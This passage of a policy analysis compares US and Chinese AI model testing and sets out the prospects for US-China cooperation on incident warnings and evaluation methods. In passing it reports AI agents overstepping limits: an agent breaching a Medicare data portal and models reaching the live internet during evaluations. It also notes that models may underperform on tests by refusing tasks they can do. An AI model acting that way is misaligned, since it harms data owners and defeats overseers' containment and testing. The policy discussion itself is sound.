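Political control of information best explains why China has a compulsory check and why it concentrates on content. Companies must file a service if the public can use it, regardless of how capable the model is. A rule aimed mainly at hacking would more likely depend on capability. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. Xu adds that China was writing rules for AI-generated content in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

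The American lead in AI best explains why Washington began testing for hacking first. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and Trump signed his order less than two months later. Chinese models were less capable at the time, so Beijing had less reason to hurry. The ministries proposed export controls on hacking tools in October, after Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 on one benchmark. That timing is consistent with this explanation, although work on the controls had begun in the first half of the year.

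America's lead does not explain how strict its rules are. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that fear of losing to China has become a standing objection to slower development, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough for the US to feel able to slow down.

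Legal tradition explains only part of the difference between the two countries. The Constitution makes it hard for an American regulator to impose China's content tests, and a Chinese ministry can issue binding rules faster than Congress can pass a law. But the United States already requires approval for new drugs and aircraft, so its legal tradition allows it to license dangerous products. Keeping the American review of AI models voluntary is largely a policy choice. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime for AI would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times.

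China's reliance on open weights helps explain the promise of automatic export licences. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that open models have suited both the industry and the government, although Beijing may now need to set limits. Publishing weights has helped Chinese companies win foreign users even though their models are behind the American frontier, so strict licensing would weaken one of their main advantages.

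But this cannot explain why China's filing rules lack hacking tests, because those rules also cover closed chatbots. The US government also exempts open-weight models from its testing framework, although the leading American developers mostly sell closed models.

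## Could the two governments share tests or warnings?

China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary also expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Nothing they have announced would make either country rely on the other's test results.

### What the governments have agreed so far

Chinese and US officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

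Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, set up the AI dialogue during talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They also held its first session, on AI's risks and benefits, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists commitments to another exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same commitments. But the White House also said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua kept using "AI". A Chinese spokesperson said only that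 China respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of that agreement is unclear, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying it first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. The agreement also does not directly affect how either country tests commercial models.

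聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November and were still discussing the agenda and participants. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Three levels of cooperation

| Level | What each side would have to tell the other | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | What happened, which systems it affected, whether it is continuing and who was running the model | Agreed in principle, with no published definition of an incident |
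| Agreeing on test methods | What a test measures, how testers set it up and how they score it | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices |
| Accepting each other's results | Detailed results, records of the testing and proof that the tested model is the one on release | No announced plan |

#### Warning of incidents

A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

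Bessent wants a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

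The two countries' existing definitions would not settle this. The American definition covers agents that act without instructions, while TC260's guide to AI emergencies ranks large-scale misinformation among the most serious incidents. If each side used its own definition, China might send a warning about misinformation when the United States expected warnings about uninstructed agents.

A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government of Australia, a close American ally, did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A channel with China would be no faster unless developers had to report incidents to their own government quickly, which no US federal law requires.

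The receiving government would then have to believe the warning. Bessent blames OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. After an accident in China, American officials would presumably also say that a company was at fault and the state was not involved. Beijing might doubt them. The Asia Society finds that close cooperation between American laboratories and the government encourages Beijing to see those laboratories as part of the national-security state. A government could also present a deliberate attack as an accident, so a useful warning would need technical evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions.

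#### Agreeing on test methods

To compare methods, testers would need to know how many attempts a model got, which tools it could use and whether anyone had removed its refusals, but they would not need each other's secret test questions. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

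Open-weight models would make sharing tests easier. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download GLM-5.2, run it on an agreed set of harmless tasks and compare scores. Since the model would be identical, any large difference would come from how they ran the tests. The governments could then work out which choices caused it.

The two governments could also exchange advice on keeping models inside their test environments. Models from both countries have reached the live internet during evaluations, and the American guidance on preventing this is already public. Better containment would protect each country from the other's mistakes without making either country's models more capable.

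#### Accepting each other's results

To rely on an American test, Chinese officials would need to know that the developer had not changed the model afterwards and that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. A low hacking score could mean that the model was safe, that it had refused tasks it could do, or that the testers had given it poor tools.

Officials could check the other government's findings on an open-weight model by repeating the test, but they would have to trust its findings on a closed model. Such trust is scarce even among allies, as Washington's September request to delay British testing showed.

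The results would also be of limited use, because the two countries mostly test for different risks.

### What a government would not want to reveal

Some test materials are dangerous to share because they could help someone carry out an attack. If testers ask a model to find an unknown flaw in real server software and it succeeds, the test record contains a working attack, and sharing it would expose every organisation that had not yet fixed the flaw. Biological tests raise a similar problem because the testers' marking guide may show which dangerous procedures would work.

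Governments would also protect the software that testers build around a model, which might let the model run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Good software of this kind can make the same model much better at hacking, so a country that shared it could improve its rival's attacks. Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards would be just as useful to an attacker.

The threshold for a dangerous result is also sensitive because it could reveal information about offensive and defensive operations, as the Asia Society notes of the secret American cyber benchmark.

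Access to the models causes a separate dispute. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety properly, but officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. Chinese officials sought access to Mythos and did not get it, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. American testers face this problem less often because they can download many of China's best models. Equal access would therefore require a much larger concession from the United States, whose strongest models are closed.

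### The Asia Society's plan, and who could take part

The Asia Society study, written before the September agreement, predicts at least one or two years of work on a layered arrangement, rather than a single arms-control treaty or a purely technical exchange. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, and national-security and diplomatic institutions would supervise them. The governments would begin with narrow measures on risks both already recognise, at a minimum cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. The measures would extend to loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic scenario.

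Cybersecurity is an awkward place to start. The study itself points to Chinese operations against American infrastructure and to accusations that Chinese companies copied American models by training on their output. It suggests that cooperating on weapons risks may be easier, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. One possible starting point is the method behind the filters that Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency developed to detect dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method with other developers, and Chinese companies could perhaps learn from it without seeing any weapons secrets.

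Choosing the participants would be difficult on both sides:

- **CAISI** has the most relevant American expertise, but its critical assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic partner.
- **The NSA** understands hacking, but the study doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early talks.
- **The State Department's arms-control bureau** handles escalation and strategic stability, but it has less experience of commercial products.
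- **China's foreign ministry** can negotiate principles, but it cannot direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the army.
- **China's commerce ministry** controls exports, but higher-ranking bodies can intervene in sensitive cases.

CnAISDA is a network, so China would probably have to send testers from its member institutions. According to the study, one hoped-for result of the dialogue is that Beijing will concentrate testing in a few members and give those institutions more power. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025. The study also identifies Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as someone to watch for on the Chinese team because he has technical knowledge and United Nations experience.

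Bessent and He both have the authority to negotiate for their leaders, which was missing from the Geneva talks, but they do not bring expertise in testing. The Treasury has rarely dealt with AI, and according to the study, Bessent's small staff will probably struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to be involved.

### Channels that already exist

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. Senior Chinese researchers, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, have signed statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group's Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These statements give officials shared language, but they do not bind any government or company.

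In November 2024, the United States launched an international network of government testers in San Francisco with nine other founding members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Chinese and American testers could do the same with GLM-5.2. But the Asia Society finds that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

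China has promoted a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi championed it at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, and the Asia Society still described it as a proposal in mid-2026. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role. A foreign ministry spokesman presents the bilateral talks as part of that wider effort in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

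In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination on safety, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. American officials are therefore more likely to work through a direct channel than through an organisation based in Shanghai, at least while Trump is president.

### Would cooperation be worth the trouble?

The best argument for cooperation is that neither country can protect itself alone. An escaped agent or a downloaded model can cross a border in seconds, and neither government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make a pathogen. One contributor to ChinaFile sees a "small but genuine" chance of an early agreement on screening orders for synthetic DNA or on safeguards in models. Screening would be useful even after a dangerous model had spread, because someone following its instructions might still need to order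 the DNA.

Each side suspects the other of wanting to use safety talks to slow its rival's AI progress. After the September summit, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, Al Bayan reports. Chinese state media have accused Americans of promoting a slowdown to keep their lead. Both suspicions make sense, since a pause by the United States alone would help China catch up, while an equal pause could preserve the American lead. These suspicions are much weaker objections to incident warnings, which do not require either country to train models more slowly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has made it easier for him to approve talks.

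Verification is a more serious difficulty. According to a ChinaFile contributor, critics say Beijing has a long record of deception in military communications and arms control. An outside government could not easily tell whether a company had run a promised test or hidden a dangerous result. This matters less for shared warnings and testing methods. The victim of an intrusion can check part of a warning against its own records, and a testing method is useful even if the country that shared it does not follow it. A promise to withhold a dangerous model, or to keep humans in charge of military decisions, would be much harder to check.

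Chip controls also limit what the two sides can agree on. Critics quoted by ChinaFile expect Beijing to use safety talks to complain about the controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told TAG24 that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But the people who lead the AI dialogue also lead the trade talks, where arguments about technology exports are hard to avoid.

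Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. The leaders met anyway, so the controls have not prevented modest cooperation. A larger bargain is less likely. Beijing would probably want better access to chips in return for strict limits on its models, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

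Even the modest agreements depend on relations that could quickly worsen. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it lapsed, Bessent and He would have to keep the AI dialogue going during a new tariff dispute.
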